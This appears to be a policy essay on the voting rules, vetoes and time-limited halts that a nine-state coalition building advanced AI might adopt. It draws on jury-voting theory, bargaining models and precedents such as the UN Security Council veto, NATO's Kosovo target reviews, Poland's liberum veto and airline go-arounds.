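Permission for a cyber operation should lapse after a few days unless the members renew it. If an operation went wrong unnoticed, its permission would then expire, though the agents would still need a technical limit to make them stop. Governments would have to vote on renewals themselves. Hastings-Woodhouse would confine the project's board to technical safety and leave strategic uses to others, while admitting that no clear line separates the two.

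### An attack under way

Suppose a rival's agents are breaking into a member's power grid, and the coalition's model could find and close the security gaps faster than any human team. If this use counts as a launch, and launches need unanimity, the attack continues while nine governments deliberate. A single government that is slow or afraid of retaliation can delay or block the defense.

Unanimity would usually fail even without fear or delay. If each member correctly recognises a real attack 80 per cent of the time, all nine will do so only 13 per cent of the time. If any one member can order a response, the coalition will respond to 87 per cent of false alarms, because at least one of the nine will mistake them for attacks. If four members can order it, the coalition will respond to 99.7 per cent of real attacks and 8.6 per cent of false alarms. Four is the best threshold when failing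 to respond to a real attack is between 4 and 64 times as bad as responding to a false alarm.

Scharpf warned that systems of joint decision are doubly vulnerable, because they may fail to agree and their members may have lost the power to act alone. Any coalition that bans its members from training their own large models, as Forethought's plan would, faces this danger. A member under attack might then have nothing of comparable ability to defend itself with.

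Even four votes may take too long. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a declassified history of CRITIC, the system that carries urgent intelligence to the US president. Even within one government, critical reports took nine and a half hours on average to reach the White House before CRITIC existed, and less than one hour in its first year.

The founders would do better to vote on defence in advance. They could authorise the model to find and repair flaws, block hostile traffic and isolate infected machines on members' networks. A member under attack could then use it immediately on its own networks, and four members could extend the response to all members' networks. The authority would lapse after, say, three days unless a majority renewed it. No single member should be able to halt the defence, because otherwise a rival could switch it off by winning over or frightening just one state.

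Some member will be tempted to describe its own attack as defence. The definition of defence should therefore depend on whose machines the model touches, which inspectors can check in the logs. Breaking into a rival's computers would need broad agreement, even in reply to an attack.

### Where "easy to stop, hard to start" fits

| Step | If the members decide nothing | Should one member be able to stop it? | Should starting need broad agreement? |
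|---|---|---|---|
| New training run | No run | Yes, for a limited time | Yes |
| First deployment | The model stays in the laboratory | Yes, while few people depend on it | Yes |
| Release of weights | The weights stay secret | Yes, during a delay before release | Yes |
| Cyber operation against a rival | No attack | Yes, though stopping may not undo the harm | Yes, with regular renewal |
| System that people rely on | It keeps running | It may freeze the system but not switch it off | Already deployed |
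| Defence of members' own networks | The attack continues | No | No, the members should approve it in advance |

The rule fits best where doing nothing is safe and the members can change their minds later. A deployed model can stop meeting these conditions without anyone deciding that it should. As hospitals and power companies come to depend on it, a sudden halt becomes more dangerous, and after a few years a right to halt that was sensible at deployment could put lives at risk. The founders would need to set a date, or a number of users, after which a single state could freeze the model but not switch it off.

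## How members vote when each holds a veto

So far we have assumed that each member objects when its tests look bad and approves when they look good. But a veto gives even an honest member a reason to vote against what its own tests suggest.

### Why a doubter might approve

Suppose a launch needs the agreement of all nine states. Each judges correctly 80 per cent of the time, and a wrong launch is 200 times as bad as a wrong refusal. The Dutch tests give a bad result. As in the reverse curse, a Dutch veto matters only if the other eight all approve. In that case there are eight good results and one bad one, so the launch is 16,384 times as likely to be good as bad. Because this is more than 200, the Netherlands should approve the launch. It should veto only if a wrong launch is more than 16,384 times as bad as a wrong refusal.

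Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) made this argument about juries in *Convicting the Innocent*. When a verdict must be unanimous, a doubtful juror's vote matters only if all the others want to convict. The juror may then decide that they can't all be wrong, and vote to convict too. Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed that unanimity can make it common both to convict the innocent and to acquit the guilty, although many people believe it protects the innocent while letting more of the guilty go free. They also showed that a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent person.

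If every doubter approved, though, an approval would tell the others nothing. The stable outcome is partly random, as it was for the actors in *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*: states with good results always approve, and states with bad results approve some of the time. Write *a* for the chance that a doubter approves. A member then approves a good launch with probability G = *q* + (1 − *q*)*a* and a bad one with probability B = (1 − *q*) + *qa*. A doubter is indifferent between approving and vetoing when

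(1 − *q*)/*q* × (G/B)^(N − 1) = loss ratio

The first term is the doubter's own bad result, and the second is the evidence in the other members' approvals. The table shows the solution for nine members with *q* = 0.8 and compares unanimity with the best threshold for honest voters.

| Loss ratio | Chance a doubter approves | Good launches that pass under unanimity | Bad launches that pass under unanimity | Best threshold | Good launches that pass it | Bad launches that pass it |
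|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 63% | 13% | 5 | 98% | 2% |
| 20 | 38% | 31% | 0.2% | 6 | 91% | 0.3% |
| 200 | 21% | 21% | 0.01% | 7 | 74% | 0.03% |

When launching a bad project and blocking a good one are equally bad, a unanimity rule makes both mistakes more often than a simple majority does. Adding members under unanimity raises the share of bad launches that pass, from 8 per cent with three members to 13 per cent with nine and nearly 16 per cent with very many.

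This danger shrinks as the stakes rise, because a doubter who fears a much larger loss approves less often. At a loss ratio of 200, bad launches pass more than 200 times as often as they would if doubters always used their vetoes. Even so, only about one in 9,000 bad launches passes, fewer than under a seven-vote rule. For someone who mainly fears catastrophe, strategic voting weakens unanimity but does not defeat its purpose. The larger drawback is that almost four in five good launches fail.

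Voting this way makes sense for the members because it raises their average payoff per project from 0.07 to 0.09, but that is still far below the 0.34 they would get under a seven-vote rule.

People do seem to vote this way. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) had groups of three and six make jury-like decisions under majority or unanimity rule, with and without discussion. Under unanimity, a large fraction of subjects voted for the equivalent of conviction when their private information pointed to innocence. The group decisions fitted the theory less well, and wrongful convictions were rarer under unanimity than under majority rule. The experiment therefore supports the theory's account of how people vote more than its warning about innocent defendants.

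### When honest voting is rational

In 1996 the political scientists David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks asked when a voter who shares the group's aims should vote as their own evidence suggests. The voter should do so if that vote would lead the group to the right choice in the one situation where it decides the outcome.

Under the seven-vote rule with a loss ratio of 200, a member should vote as its own tests suggest. Its vote decides the matter when six of the others approve and two object. If its tests look good, the count is seven to two and the odds are 1,024 to 1, so it should approve. If they look bad, the count is six to three and the odds are 64 to 1, so it should object.

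With a threshold of five, a member's vote is decisive when the other eight split four to four. Even a member with good results then faces odds of only 4 to 1 in the project's favor, so it should vote no. Setting the threshold too low leads members with good results to object, while setting it too high leads members with doubts to approve. Voting honestly is rational when the threshold is the one the coalition should choose given its evidence and loss ratio.

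Members also have reason to vote honestly again when a veto causes only a short halt. On the earlier figures, the loss ratio is 20,000 when an objection delays the project by only a month, so even a lone doubter should object, provided that the month will settle the question. Members are tempted to keep quiet mostly when a veto would end the project.

### A vote between yes and veto

Under unanimity, a member can't express a doubt without blocking the decision. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe see this as the source of unanimity's problems in *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule* (2016; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2018). In their paper, members choose between yes, no and veto. A proposal passes if a majority votes yes and nobody vetoes it, though the required number of yes votes can also be set higher or lower.

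In the model, most members share the group's aims but don't know whether the proposal is good. Others would lose from it whether or not it is good, and nobody else knows who they are. A member who would lose always vetoes, so the proposal fails under both unanimity and the three-vote rule. The rest can therefore vote as if everyone shared their aims, because their votes affect the outcome only when everyone does. Under the three-vote rule, they can vote a plain no to report a bad result and still let the other votes outweigh it.

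In the paper's example, three members are each right two-thirds of the time, and wrongly going ahead is as bad as wrongly holding back. The best use of their evidence is to go ahead when at least two have good results, which the three-vote rule always does. Bouton and colleagues write that unanimity makes the right decision about 88 per cent of the time. This figure seems to be a ratio, because solving the example gives unanimity a 65 per cent chance of being right and the three-vote rule a 74 per cent chance, and 65 is 88 per cent of 74.

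They prove that no member does worse under the three-vote rule than under unanimity, whatever its private information. Their earlier version, *Get Rid of Unanimity* (2014), also considers majority voting, and shows that the three-vote rule reaches the best decision at least as often as either alternative and more often than at least one of them. Members can use the three votes to do whatever they would have done under either of the other rules, so the extra option can't hurt them if they coordinate well.

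Members may not coordinate well. If they expect nobody to vote no without vetoing, a no has the same effect as a yes, and the group votes as it would under unanimity. Bouton and colleagues think this outcome is unlikely because it breaks down if there is even a small chance that doubters will vote no.

Some members may also fear a wrong launch more than others do. In an extension with three members, a cautious member vetoes if its tests look bad and votes no if they look good, while a neutral member votes no if its tests look bad and yes if they look good. Under unanimity, a sufficiently cautious member would veto whatever its tests showed. Bouton and colleagues found that the three-vote rule did better than unanimity for every combination of values they tried on a fine grid, though they proved this algebraically only for some of them.

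For nine states at a loss ratio of 200, the rule would need seven yes votes and no veto. If no state has a private reason to object, 74 per cent of good launches pass, compared with 21 per cent under unanimity. Above a loss ratio of 16,384, one bad result outweighs eight good ones, so doubters veto under both rules and the two rules give the same outcome.

A coalition that needs seven votes to launch and lets any member halt the project already has this ballot in effect, because a member can vote no without using the halt. One state can still stop what the other eight want. But the coalition would behave quite differently from one that votes by unanimity, as long as honest doubters settle for voting no. They would save the permanent halt for evidence that outweighs everyone else's, or for a threat to their own vital interests.

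This works only if the launch threshold is high enough. At a loss ratio of 200, a state that voted no should accept a seven-to-two vote to launch, because the odds favor the launch by 1,024 to 1. After a five-to-four vote, the odds are only 4 to 1, and even the states that voted yes should want to stop the launch.

### Testing the three-vote rule

The same three economists tested the rule on volunteers in *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* (2016), which *Games and Economic Behavior* published in 2017. Each group had to guess whether the true colour was red or blue. Every member saw a private signal that was more likely to be right than wrong, and all of them earned money if the group's choice was correct. They voted simultaneously, without talking. Red was the default, so a single veto was enough to make it the group's choice.

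When red and blue signals were equally reliable, groups using the three-vote rule made about a third as many mistakes as groups using unanimity. Nearly all the improvement came from blue proposals that unanimity would have wrongly rejected. When a single red signal was conclusive, the two rules did about equally well, as the theory predicts.

Bouton and colleagues also tested whether the names of the votes matter. In some sessions the ballot offered blue, red and a veto. In others the rule was the same, but the options were blue, abstain and red, and a vote for red was the veto. The researchers expected less sophisticated players to pick the option that matched their signal, and so to veto when they only meant to express a doubt. Their data strongly supported the idea that the wording can change the outcome. An AI coalition should therefore print "no" and "veto" on the ballot as separate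 choices. The European Union uses the less helpful wording in its constructive abstention, which lets a state stay out of a foreign-policy decision without blocking it.

### What the members tell one another

The three-vote rule has the clearest advantage when discussing the evidence first is impossible or too burdensome. Jurors do talk, and a split jury usually leads to a mistrial instead of an acquittal. In *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, Coughlan (1997) added each of these features to the model. He found general conditions under which honest voting is rational and unanimity makes fewer errors than any other rule. A month's halt followed by a new vote is rather like a mistrial, which is another reason to prefer it to a permanent veto.

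Members can be more honest with each other when each holds a veto. Bouton and colleagues note that a state which would lose from a launch has no need to mislead the others if it can veto the launch later. Under majority rule it has to win votes, so it will claim that its tests look bad even if they don't. But this benefit of the veto disappears once members differ enough in how they weigh launching a harmful project against halting a good one. A cautious state may then exaggerate its doubts to sway the rest.

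In a 2011 experiment by Goeree and Yariv, letting people talk before voting greatly reduced the influence of the voting rule. Governments in an AI coalition would surely talk too and share many test results, but they would be slower to share secret intelligence or their real fears about one another.

The host's reports may be the hardest to trust, because the host runs the laboratory and wants to launch. Li and Xu (2024), in *Learning and Communication Towards Unanimous Consent*, study a project that needs the consent of two parties, one of which runs the test and can misreport the result. They find that the tester does best with a test that returns only "propose" or "don't propose".

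Suppose a safety score can fall anywhere between 0 and 100 with equal probability. The host gains from launching if the score is above 40, and the other states gain only if it is above 75. If only the host learns the exact score, then whenever it is above 40, the host will claim whatever number wins the others' consent. The others know this, and they refuse because scores between 40 and 100 average 70, which is below their threshold of 75.

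Now suppose the host commits to a test that shows only whether the score is above 50. Passing scores average 75, which is just enough for the others to agree. If the model fails, its expected score is 25, and the host doesn't want to launch it either. The host gains the others' consent by learning less about its model.

In an extension with many parties, Li and Xu find that the tester needs to persuade only the party least likely to agree. They also show that lower payoffs can sometimes benefit a tester by reducing its temptation to lie about a failed test. A host that had to pay for the damage from a bad launch might therefore win consent more easily. Such arrangements would be unnecessary if inspectors ran their own tests.

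A host might also pressure the other members until they all vote yes. *When Consensus Acquits* argues that if somebody may have captured the judges, a court should distrust a unanimous vote, because honest and captured panels can both produce one, but it can still learn from a lone dissent. If the other states in the coalition depend on the host for chips or military protection, an eight-to-one vote is at least evidence that one of them felt free to object.

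### A veto as protection

Bouton and colleagues observe that many international organisations could not exist without some form of veto. A government may refuse to join unless it can block any decision that would seriously harm it. Suppose the coalition wants to deploy a model that would handle most legal and financial work. Eight states expect to gain, but the ninth earns much of its income from banks and law firms. The ninth may agree that the model is safe and still veto deployment to protect that income, in which case pooling the evidence would not change its vote.

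The three-vote rule fits a group that wants change only if no member loses. If each of nine states has a 10 per cent chance of losing from any given launch, at least one will veto 61 per cent of launches, including those that would bring the others enormous benefits. Bouton and colleagues suggest that a group could require more than one veto to block a proposal, though they only conjecture that this would work as well. Requiring two would reduce the share of launches blocked to 23 per cent, but a state that was the only loser would have no protection.

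Founders could limit the permanent veto to a short list of interests, such as a member's territory, its own networks and its agreed share of the model's use. Any other objection would count as an ordinary vote against. A member could still stretch the list to cover other things it disliked, so an outside panel would have to judge disputes over what the list covered.

A group could also require a majority within each of several subgroups. According to Bouton and colleagues, Maug and Yilmaz showed in 2002 that this can protect minorities and still make good use of information when everyone knows what the others want. Forethought's double two-thirds rule for major decisions has a similar structure, because neither the United States nor the smaller states could pass one without the other.

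### Who holds the hostage

The member who writes the proposal may do better than the member who can veto it, although people usually imagine the veto holder as the one who makes demands. Fox and Polborn (2022), in *Veto Institutions, Hostage-taking, and Tacit Cooperation*, model two parties, where one proposes a package of projects and the other can veto it. Some projects benefit both parties, and others benefit one at the other's expense. No project continues unless the parties approve it again each time.

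Suppose an AI coalition plans a model that finds security gaps in every member's power grid, and the project is worth 1 to the host and 1 to a smaller state. The host could add a clause giving its own agencies first use, which would raise the project's value to the host by 0.7 and lower its value to the smaller state by 0.3. A second clause, giving the host's companies cheaper access, would add 0.4 for the host and subtract 0.6 for the smaller state. The smaller state wants a data centre on its territory, which would add 0.7 for the smaller state and subtract 0.3 for the host.

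| Rule | What passes | Host's gain | Smaller state's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No veto | Shared model and both host clauses | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Veto over the whole package | Shared model and both host clauses | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Veto over each item | Shared model only | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Each side strikes items in turn | Shared model, first use and the data centre | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The smaller state gains nothing from a veto over the whole package, because the host offers a package just good enough to accept. A veto over each item prevents this, but it also prevents the trade that would have left both better off. Fox and Polborn propose letting the two sides strike items in turn until neither wants to remove another. If the smaller state strikes the host's first use, the host can strike the data centre, so neither strikes either item.

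A member can use its veto to demand its own clauses when something everyone wants will lapse without a new agreement. The monthly renewal rule for training runs would create this opportunity every month. If a run continued until somebody stopped it, the host would have fewer chances to attach its own clauses.

The ranking can change when the parties deal with each other for years. Fox and Polborn find that a norm of not exploiting power holds up best with no veto or with a veto over each item, because under those rules the parties have more to lose if cooperation breaks down. They also find that no form of veto restrains a party that controls both the proposal and its approval. If the United States wrote the motions and held 52 per cent of the votes, it would have that control over every ordinary decision in Forethought's project.

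### How a veto changes what members propose

A member who needs a sceptic's consent has a reason to improve the proposal. Hirsch and Shotts (2025), in *Veto Players and Policy Development*, modelled this with the US Senate in mind. Two rival policy developers each choose a policy's position on a left–right scale and can spend effort on its quality, which everyone values. A centrist picks a policy, and either of two veto players, one on each side, can block it.

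Each person's satisfaction is the policy's quality minus the square of its distance from the position they prefer. Suppose the status quo is at 0.5, a developer at −1 wants to move it left, and a veto player at 1 prefers to keep it. The developer has to add enough quality to make up for the move to the veto player. If the effort of producing each unit of quality lowers the developer's satisfaction by 2.5 and no rival competes, the developer's best proposal is at 0.2 with a quality of 0.39. The satisfaction of a centrist at 0 then rises from −0.25 to 0.35. If the veto player is at 2 instead, the developer proposes nothing, because the quality needed for even a small move left would take more effort than the move is worth to the developer.

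Hirsch and Shotts find that very moderate veto players also do harm, because they weaken competition between developers without prompting much extra effort. A veto helps the centrist only if its holder is hard, but not impossible, to please.

For an AI coalition, a project's quality would include its safety work. A host that needs the vote of a worried but persuadable state may pay for better safeguards, more testing or a fallback for hospitals. The earlier calculations leave out this benefit because they treat each project's quality as fixed. But if a member opposes advanced AI altogether, no safety work will win its vote, so the host has no reason to do any for that member's sake. A coalition that gives such a member a permanent veto should expect few proposals.

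### The price of a halt

Suppose a launch is worth 1 to each of the nine states, and any one of them can block it permanently. If the others believe a state will do so, they should be willing to give up as much as 8 between them for its consent, in chips, money or votes on something else. Several states may demand such concessions at once. If four of them each demand 3, the demands total 12, more than the 9 the whole project is worth, and a launch that everyone wants may fail.

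The shorter the halt a member can impose, the less it can demand for lifting it. On the earlier figures, each state loses a hundredth of the launch's benefit if the launch is delayed by a month, so a member that can stop the launch for only a month can demand at most 0.08 of that benefit from the other eight combined. Letting six of the nine members override a halt would therefore limit extortion as well as honest error. If a rival is close behind, a month's delay does more harm, so the member can demand more.

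Selling consent is sometimes legitimate. The state that expects to lose its banks and law firms has a good claim to compensation, and a payment may be the only way for the other eight to go ahead without harming it. But a member can describe any demand as a safety concern. Asking members for their reasons and sending the evidence to an independent panel would make that pretence harder to keep up.

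A state might also call a halt because it is building its own model. If its national laboratory is six months behind the shared one, six months of halts would let it catch up, so it would gain from them even if it thought the shared model was perfectly safe. The other members would mistake this motive for caution. Forethought's ban on large training runs outside the project removes the motive as long as members obey it.

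Charging a fee for each halt would discourage both extortion and stalling, but it would also deter honest members from asking for one. A lone doubter at a loss ratio of 200 is right to ask for a month's pause, yet the pause improves its own expected payoff by only about 0.002. Any larger fee would deter it from asking, even though the nine states together would gain nine times as much.

A better condition requires a state that halts the shared project to stop any comparable work of its own and let inspectors check that it has. This places almost no burden on an honest member with no such work, and it removes the advantage of halting for a member that wanted time to catch up. The condition can't stop work in a laboratory that the inspectors don't know about.

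## What members have done with the power to stop

The UN Security Council, the old Polish parliament and airline cockpits have all let one state or one person stop something others wanted to continue. In some cases, members used this power so often that the institution could barely work. In others, they hardly ever used it, even when they had good reason to.

### Five states at the Security Council

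The Security Council has 15 members, five of them permanent: Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States. A resolution on anything except procedure needs nine votes in favour, and it fails if any permanent member votes against it. In the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, any member of the Council could block action. According to Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026), that rule led to gridlock, so the UN's founders limited the veto to the great powers, which refused to join without it. Security organisations are still more likely than other international organisations to require unanimity. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) notes that this makes states more willing to join but slows decisions.

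By 7 April 2026 the five permanent members of the UN Security Council had blocked 265 proposals, according to *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026). Russia, including the Soviet Union before it, had cast 156 of the 320 vetoes, the United States 94, Britain 30, China 22 and France 18. Sixty of the vetoes kept a state out of the UN. The Soviet Union cast 51 of those, mostly because it expected the applicants to vote with the West. The deadlock ended in December 1955 with a trade that let in sixteen states from both camps together, though opinions of the individual applicants had changed little.

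It's hard to tell from a vote whether a government is correcting an error or protecting an interest. When the United States vetoed a resolution condemning Israeli settlements in 2011, it argued that the resolution would hinder peace talks, and Bostrom and colleagues cite this as a possible case of honest disagreement about the common good. But vetoes cluster around certain subjects, whereas random misjudgements would be scattered across many. The United States has mostly used its veto to protect Israel, and Russia has vetoed 18 drafts on Syria since 2011. Between 1974 and 1981 Britain, France and the United States, which had strong economic ties with South Africa, jointly vetoed ten drafts on South Africa and Namibia. Lasting differences of judgement could also produce this clustering, but they don't easily explain why each government's doubts so often favour its own friends.

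How often members use the veto also depends on how well they get along. Under the same rule, they blocked 10 draft resolutions in the 1990s and 37 between 2015 and 2024. Britain and France have not cast a veto since December 1989.

The UN Security Council has no way to override a veto, and a veto never expires. Since April 2022 the General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of each veto, unless it is already holding an emergency session on the subject. Vetoing states don't have to explain themselves there, but up to the end of 2025 they all chose to speak. Even so, vetoes blocked seven drafts in 2024, the most since 1986. The wars in Ukraine and Gaza may explain much of that, so the debates may still have deterred some vetoes. After Russia and China vetoed a resolution on Iran in September 2026, the Assembly met on 1 October (Global Issues, *UN Member States weigh latest Security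 Council veto, this time on Iran*, 2026). Russia cast another veto four weeks later.

A Russian veto helped to end a UN peacekeeping mission that both Russia and the United States had proposed to keep for at least another six months. The mission had been in Western Sahara for 35 years, and its mandate was due to expire the day after the Security Council voted. Russia vetoed an American draft that would have closed the mission the following April and supported Moroccan sovereignty over the territory. A Russian draft would have extended the mission for a year on its existing terms, but only three members voted for it (Lederer, 2026, *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*).

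A coalition that had to renew its training runs by vote could lose one in the same way if its members all wanted to continue but disagreed about the terms. It could avoid this by extending a run for another month on its old terms whenever members want to renew it but can't agree on new ones.

NATO is a closer comparison than the Security Council for the AI project in Forethought's plan. The project's nine founders are allies or close partners, whereas the Security Council includes states that treat each other as adversaries.

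### Choosing targets over Kosovo

NATO decides by consensus, so any member can block an operation. In March 1999 its 19 members began bombing Yugoslavia to stop the violence against Albanians in Kosovo. They acted without Security Council authorization because they feared that Russia, and possibly China, would veto it. They expected the bombing to last two days, but it lasted 78.

The allies' governments also wanted to review individual targets. *Kosovo Air Operations* (2001), a study by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that many targets went to senior American authorities, NATO's council and some individual allies for review, which often added two weeks. American military doctrine would have let the commander choose targets within general political guidance. Of the 778 fixed targets that the commanding general had approved, 495 needed higher approval, and more than 150 were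 still waiting for it when the campaign ended.

These figures don't show how often an ally refused a target, because some of the 495 may have gone only to American authorities. The allies also had mixed motives. They worried about killing civilians, paying to rebuild Yugoslavia and losing public support at home, and one member had historic and religious ties to the Serbs.

Approving targets one at a time also made strikes less effective. Planners trying to shut down an oil refinery submitted several targets but received permission for only some, so the refinery kept partly working. Late changes of mind also led commanders to call back aircraft already on their way. Some senior officials thought the campaign lasted two or three times longer than necessary. But GAO relied heavily on interviews with people in American commands, who had reason to prefer their own doctrine. It also acknowledged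 that NATO stayed united throughout, perhaps because of these compromises. The allies might not have kept going if they had had no say over the targets.

The reviews got lighter during the campaign. The commanding general was eventually allowed to approve mobile targets himself, as well as fixed targets where he expected fewer than 20 civilian casualties. An AI coalition planning a cyber operation against a rival could start this way, with members voting on the whole plan and on a limit to the harm it may do. If they voted on each machine instead, they would risk repeating what happened with the refinery.

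The comparison has limits. NATO could usually wait two weeks to bomb a target, but a rival might repair a security flaw in that time. On the other hand, a coalition would probably have far fewer model launches to decide on than NATO had targets, so it could review each one for longer. Kosovo also does not show how allies would use a right to halt, because their reviews mostly delayed new strikes rather than stopping the campaign.

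### One deputy against the Polish parliament

Poland's parliament, the Sejm, gave each deputy a much stronger power, the liberum veto. The deputies treated all the laws of a session as a single whole, so one deputy who objected could end the session and cancel everything already agreed. The veto was first used this way in 1652, when Władysław Siciński refused to let the Sejm sit beyond its six-week limit, which undid the whole session's work.

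Deputies later used the veto so often that only one Sejm passed any laws during the reign of Augustus III, from 1733 to 1763. Rich nobles and foreign governments paid deputies to object. In 1764 Russia and Prussia agreed to preserve Poland's constitution, including the veto, because they wanted a weak neighbour.

Nothing could undo an objection in an ordinary session of the Sejm, but nobles could get around the liberum veto by forming a confederation, a sworn league whose assembly decided by majority. The Sejm that met in 1788 took this form, so no deputy could break it up, and its constitution of 3 May 1791 abolished the veto. Russia invaded the next year, and by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided up the whole country. The veto was only one reason for Poland's collapse, along with a weak monarchy and a small army.

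An AI coalition would have far fewer members than a parliament for an outsider to win over. If a rival had a 1 per cent chance of bribing any particular member, it would have about a 9 per cent chance of bribing at least one in a coalition of nine, and a 78 per cent chance in a parliament of 150. A government is also harder to bribe than a single deputy, though a rival may be able to threaten its trade or energy supply. The Polish case gives a stronger reason to limit what a halt can stop. A halt should stop one training run or one model and leave the coalition's other decisions standing.

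### Landings that crews continue

Many airlines let either pilot call for a go-around, in which the crew breaks off the landing, climbs away and usually tries again. Airline policies generally require one if the approach is unstable below a set height, for example because the aircraft is too fast or off its flight path.

Flight crews rarely go around, meaning break off the landing, when their approach is unstable. In *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a study for the Flight Safety Foundation, Blajev and Curtis (2017) report that 3.5 to 4 per cent of approaches are unstable and that crews land anyway in 95 to 97 per cent of those cases. They think going around could prevent about half of all aviation accidents, though they call the studies behind that estimate somewhat subjective.

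The project surveyed 2,340 pilots. Those who had flown both a go-around and an unstable landing in the past five years were randomly assigned to recall one or the other, so that the comparison wasn't just between two kinds of pilot. Pilots who had gone around rated the risk of the instability 4.2 on a six-point scale, while those who had landed rated it 2.4. Some of the difference in risk was real, because pilots who went around reported more wind shear and poor visibility. But those who landed were also more likely to feel pressure from the rest of the crew and to hold back because of the cockpit hierarchy. Among all the pilots, 56 per cent of those describing a go-around remembered someone prompting the crew to go around, compared with 13 per cent of those describing a landing.

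Fear of the airline explains little of pilots' reluctance to go around. No more than 7 per cent in any group said their airline reprimanded pilots for going around, while nearly half said it reprimanded them for landing from an unstable approach. Pilots who had landed were much more likely than those who had gone around to think afterwards that they had made the wrong decision. The pilots chose to take part, and all their answers were from memory.

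Most of the landings that pilots described had been normal, which probably taught them that continuing was safe. That belief wasn't always wrong. Crews reported a potentially hazardous outcome in one go-around in ten, and many pilots thought the official criteria were unrealistic. Blajev and Curtis accept that crews should go around only when landing would be more dangerous, and that existing guidance may require go-arounds for approaches with very little risk.

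A couple of airlines told the project that their crews went around in nearly every case where the policy required it, so the low rate elsewhere isn't inevitable. Blajev and Curtis recommend automatic warnings, which they think could be the most effective measure, and want managers to investigate every unstable landing without punishing the crew. The warnings resemble automatic halts at agreed limits, and an AI coalition could copy the investigations by reviewing every case in which a member had a bad result but let the work go on.

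A go-around, in which pilots abandon a landing and try again, resembles a month's halt to an AI project because both are short and allow another attempt. But pilots decide in seconds and share the danger of a bad landing, so neither pilot has much reason to stop for private gain. Governments have more time to decide and more to gain from stopping. Like pilots, though, they would have to interrupt colleagues over evidence that might turn out to mean nothing.

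### When the others need votes to prevent it

Two international agreements put the burden on those who want to prevent action. The first is the 2015 deal in which Iran limited its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Security Council Resolution 2231 let any state taking part in the deal report that Iran was seriously breaking it. Under what diplomats called the snapback, UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote.

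In 2020, two years after leaving the Iran nuclear deal, the United States tried to use the deal's snapback provision to restore UN sanctions. Most Security Council members replied that it was no longer a participant, and the Council did not treat the sanctions as restored. An AI coalition would need to specify in advance whether a state that has withdrawn or stopped paying can still halt a project.

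Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback of UN sanctions in August 2025, arguing that Iran had failed to meet its commitments. Only four of the Security Council's 15 members then voted to keep the sanctions lifted, so the three states had plenty of support and no one had to use a veto. The sanctions returned on 27 September, according to The Times of Israel's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). The right to use the snapback was due to expire with Resolution 2231 on 18 October, which probably encouraged the three to act. A coalition that gives each member a halt right for a fixed period should expect a rush of halts near the end.

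The sanctions were easier to bring back than to enforce. Russia and China say that the snapback was invalid and that the sanctions ended for good on 18 October 2025. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the two rejected all eight candidates for the panel of experts that was to monitor the sanctions. In September they vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, although 11 members voted for it. The committee in charge had no chair and could not work. Britain insists that the sanctions still bind every state, but no UN panel is checking who breaks them.

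One member's power to trigger a rule achieves little if others can later withhold the staff who enforce it. In an AI project, a halt would have to come automatically with inspectors, their budget and their access to the data centres. Otherwise, a host that opposed the halt could leave it formally in force but refuse to let anyone check compliance. The restored sanctions fell mainly on Iran, whereas a halt in a shared laboratory would also delay the state that called it.

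The other agreement is the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. Any member may demand a challenge inspection of a site in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's Executive Council (31 of its 41 members) vote within 12 hours to stop it because the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the state that asked nor the state under suspicion may take part in the decision. If the request turns out to be an abuse, the Council can consider making the state that asked pay towards the inspection.

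No state is known to have used its right under the Chemical Weapons Convention to demand an inspection of another member. After the 2018 nerve-agent poisoning in Salisbury, Britain blamed Russia and invited the treaty's inspectors to take samples in England, but it did not demand an inspection of Russian sites. A state that demands an inspection risks a demand in return, may have to reveal intelligence, and looks foolish if inspectors find nothing. The right may also deter some violations merely by existing, in which case the lack of requests would partly be a success, but nobody can measure how much it deters.

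For nine states, three-quarters means seven votes. If neither the state that requested the inspection nor the host could vote, all seven others would have to agree to prevent it. That is a sensible bar for an inspection, which does little harm if it finds nothing, but it would be too high for ending a halt, because one ally of the state that called the halt could keep the project stopped.

### Why members stop too much or too little

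Across these cases, use of the power seems to follow what the member itself gains or loses by using it.

| Power | What the member gains or loses by using it | How often members have used it | What ends its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council veto | Protects a friend or an interest; the state may face a public debate | 265 proposals blocked by April 2026 | A new agreement, or states acting outside the Council |
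| Review of targets in Kosovo | Reassures voters at home; may strain the alliance | Number of refusals unknown | Approval, often after two more weeks |
| Liberum veto | Protects a patron, sometimes for a bribe | Only one Sejm passed laws under Augustus III | Nothing within that session |
| Go-around | Avoids a risky landing; may be awkward in the cockpit | 3 to 5 per cent of unstable approaches | Another approach |
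| Snapback | Punishes a breach; damages relations with Iran and its partners | Once with effect, in 2025 | A new Council resolution |
| Challenge inspection | May expose a violation; invites retaliation | No known request | The end of the inspection |

Members use the power to stop too often when they gain from the stop itself, others bear most of the loss, and the stop lasts until the others make a deal. They use it too rarely when the danger is uncertain, objecting means confronting a colleague or partner, and ignoring a warning usually does no harm. The first pattern fits the predictions about bargaining with vetoes. The Kosovo campaign falls between the two patterns because allies that wanted it to succeed had a reason to limit their objections.

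In the same AI coalition, some members could halt projects for private reasons while others hesitate to halt bad ones. Suppose one member in ten always halts projects for private reasons. The rest rely only on tests that are right 80 per cent of the time, and they are as hesitant as airline crews, so they act on only 4 per cent of the results that indicate a bad project. If half of all projects are bad, about 85 per cent of the members who call a halt would be doing so for private reasons. The others would soon learn to distrust all halts, including honest ones.

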